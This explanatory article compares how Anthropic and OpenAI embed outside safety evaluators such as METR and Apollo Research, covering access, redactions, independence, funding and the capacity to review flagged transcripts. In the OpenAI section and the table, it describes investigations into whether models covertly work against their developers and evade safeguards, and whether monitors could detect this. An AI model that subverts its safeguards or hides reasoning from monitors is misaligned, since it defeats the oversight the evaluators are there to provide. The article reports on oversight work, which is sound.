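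METR's objection now looks well founded, because the twofold acceleration it estimated at Anthropic in November happened without full automation. But the estimate is METR's own, so it supports the objection less strongly than a similar finding from someone else would.

For the May review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers could follow METR's criticism of the argument but not examine that evidence.

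OpenAI tried a closer arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The two researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

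### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Reuters had reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations by the time of the announcement.

The six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae quotes Anthropic as saying employees can share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

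Anthropic withholds architectural details from evaluators because they may also work with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The withholding will matter little in most safety tests, since evaluators can study what a model does without knowing how its layers connect. It matters more when they assess how far Claude is designing its own successors, because Claude might propose a new architecture.

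METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. This is a clear improvement on the summer arrangement at OpenAI, because readers will at least know when METR disagrees with a redaction.

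METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic's plan has three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
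- The third adds access like an employee's.

To protect its secrets, Anthropic also requires the six to keep their work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, so those colleagues cannot check the evidence and catch the team's mistakes before it publishes.

### Four narrower investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI gave each organisation a different task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of the announcement.

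| Evaluator | Task | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, to find faults and improve alignment | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed; separately, assess the monitors | The largest reinforcement learning run; scope of the monitor study still under discussion in November |
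| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This matters because a good test achieves little if managers ignore the results.

Apollo's pilot has the best-documented terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will receive relevant code and training data, as well as records of rewards and reasoning from training, and will be able to question checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or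 intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

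Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if the system's logs showed the gap or if OpenAI attested to it. If there were no logs and OpenAI declined, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused to attest and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having office rumors published, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its employees know.

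### Critics of OpenAI's September pledge

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but says their terms do not meet that promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with doubts about a safety test might well stay silent under that rule.

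OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that people running independent experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

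### How the two arrangements compare

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Agreed with OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Model design | Architecture normally withheld | Source code where the task needs it; OpenAI can protect intellectual property |
| Data and tests | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Selected data, checkpoints and test results |
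| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none; the others' terms are unclear |
| Publication | No veto; set categories of redaction | Apollo publishes its conclusions, subject to redactions and attestation |

A narrow investigation can do as well as a broad one. Suppose half of all serious faults arise in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and METR finds 80% of those, or 40% of the total. A team free to look anywhere might have so little time for each area that it also found only 40%. But if only a tenth of the faults arise in the largest run, the narrow investigation finds just 8% of the total. OpenAI's choice of its largest run is sensible if new dangers are most likely to appear there.

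As the companies have described them, neither arrangement lets evaluators stop a training run or delay a release. The evaluators can publish a warning, but the developer decides how to respond. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike bank examiners, whom a bank cannot send away, METR works at Anthropic by agreement.

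### Money and the fear of losing access

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. The companies give it access to models and tokens for running them, which METR says it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably afford to buy tokens if the companies stopped providing them, but it has no substitute for access to unreleased models.

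Anthropic's other evaluators differ in their financial ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the consultancy Accenture's work, while the nonprofits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

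Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which suggests some independence. But helping a developer debug its models is a different service from auditing them publicly, even if both make the models safer.

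*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman argues that the rules' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the rules cannot deal with the prospect of future access. An evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody makes a threat.

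METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May and still received its closest access in October, so Bak-Coleman's description of such evaluations as clearly captured is too strong for METR's record there. But one case cannot show what happens to evaluators whom companies never invite back. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and over many years a company could drop the severe ones and keep the lenient ones without asking any evaluator to change its findings. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators, or a company could guarantee them access for a fixed number of years.

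### Six people and the models that help them

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the team at Anthropic is far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He would judge the scheme by whether the number of evaluators grows with the models' capabilities. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the announcement the best news he'd seen all week.

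Anthropic's monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts each week in August, which illustrates Krell's point about volume. If all six evaluators spent 40 hours a week just reading these transcripts, at five minutes each, they would get through 2,880 a week, or about 3%. A random sample of that size would show how common a problem is, but it could easily miss a rare one, as could the smaller samples that Anthropic's staff read for Opus 4.6.

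Evaluators can cover more material by giving part of the reading to AI agents. Three researchers, two of them from METR, did this while investigating the Hugging Face break-in during six days on site at OpenAI. They acknowledged having to delegate much of the analysis to agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

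The published terms do not appear to specify which models the embedded teams will use. If METR searched Anthropic's records with Claude, it might miss the same faults that Anthropic's Claude monitors miss, since models in one family often share errors. Using a rival's model would reduce that risk but could mean sending Anthropic's confidential records to a competitor. METR could instead run a model with public weights on Anthropic's computers, though that model might be less capable.

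### The November report on Anthropic

The embedded team did not produce METR's 5 November report on the pace of research at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedding scheme and had begun well before it, according to the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. No report from the embedded teams at either company appears to have been public by early December.

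The November report is an early example of how redaction can limit even a well-informed evaluator. METR had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its own conclusions, but the redactions removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Those bottlenecks help determine whether research will keep accelerating or slow down again, so readers have to trust METR on one of the most important questions in the report.

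Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on the report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the threshold. Outsiders can thus publicly dispute a developer's view of whether it has crossed a threshold, but the developer still decides whether its rules apply.

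### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in late September 2026. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary and that evaluators still have no uniform rules. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

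State lawmakers have also taken up outside audits in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405 and SB 813). In early versions of the Californian bills, AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved private body certified them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. It calls for independent outside evaluations of signatories' riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's AI Office has since held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

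Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose a common way to describe types and levels of access, because evaluators who get little information or time cannot test a model rigorously. Until regulators settle on such a standard, one company could offer a few days with a finished model and another months with its training records, and both could call the access appropriate.
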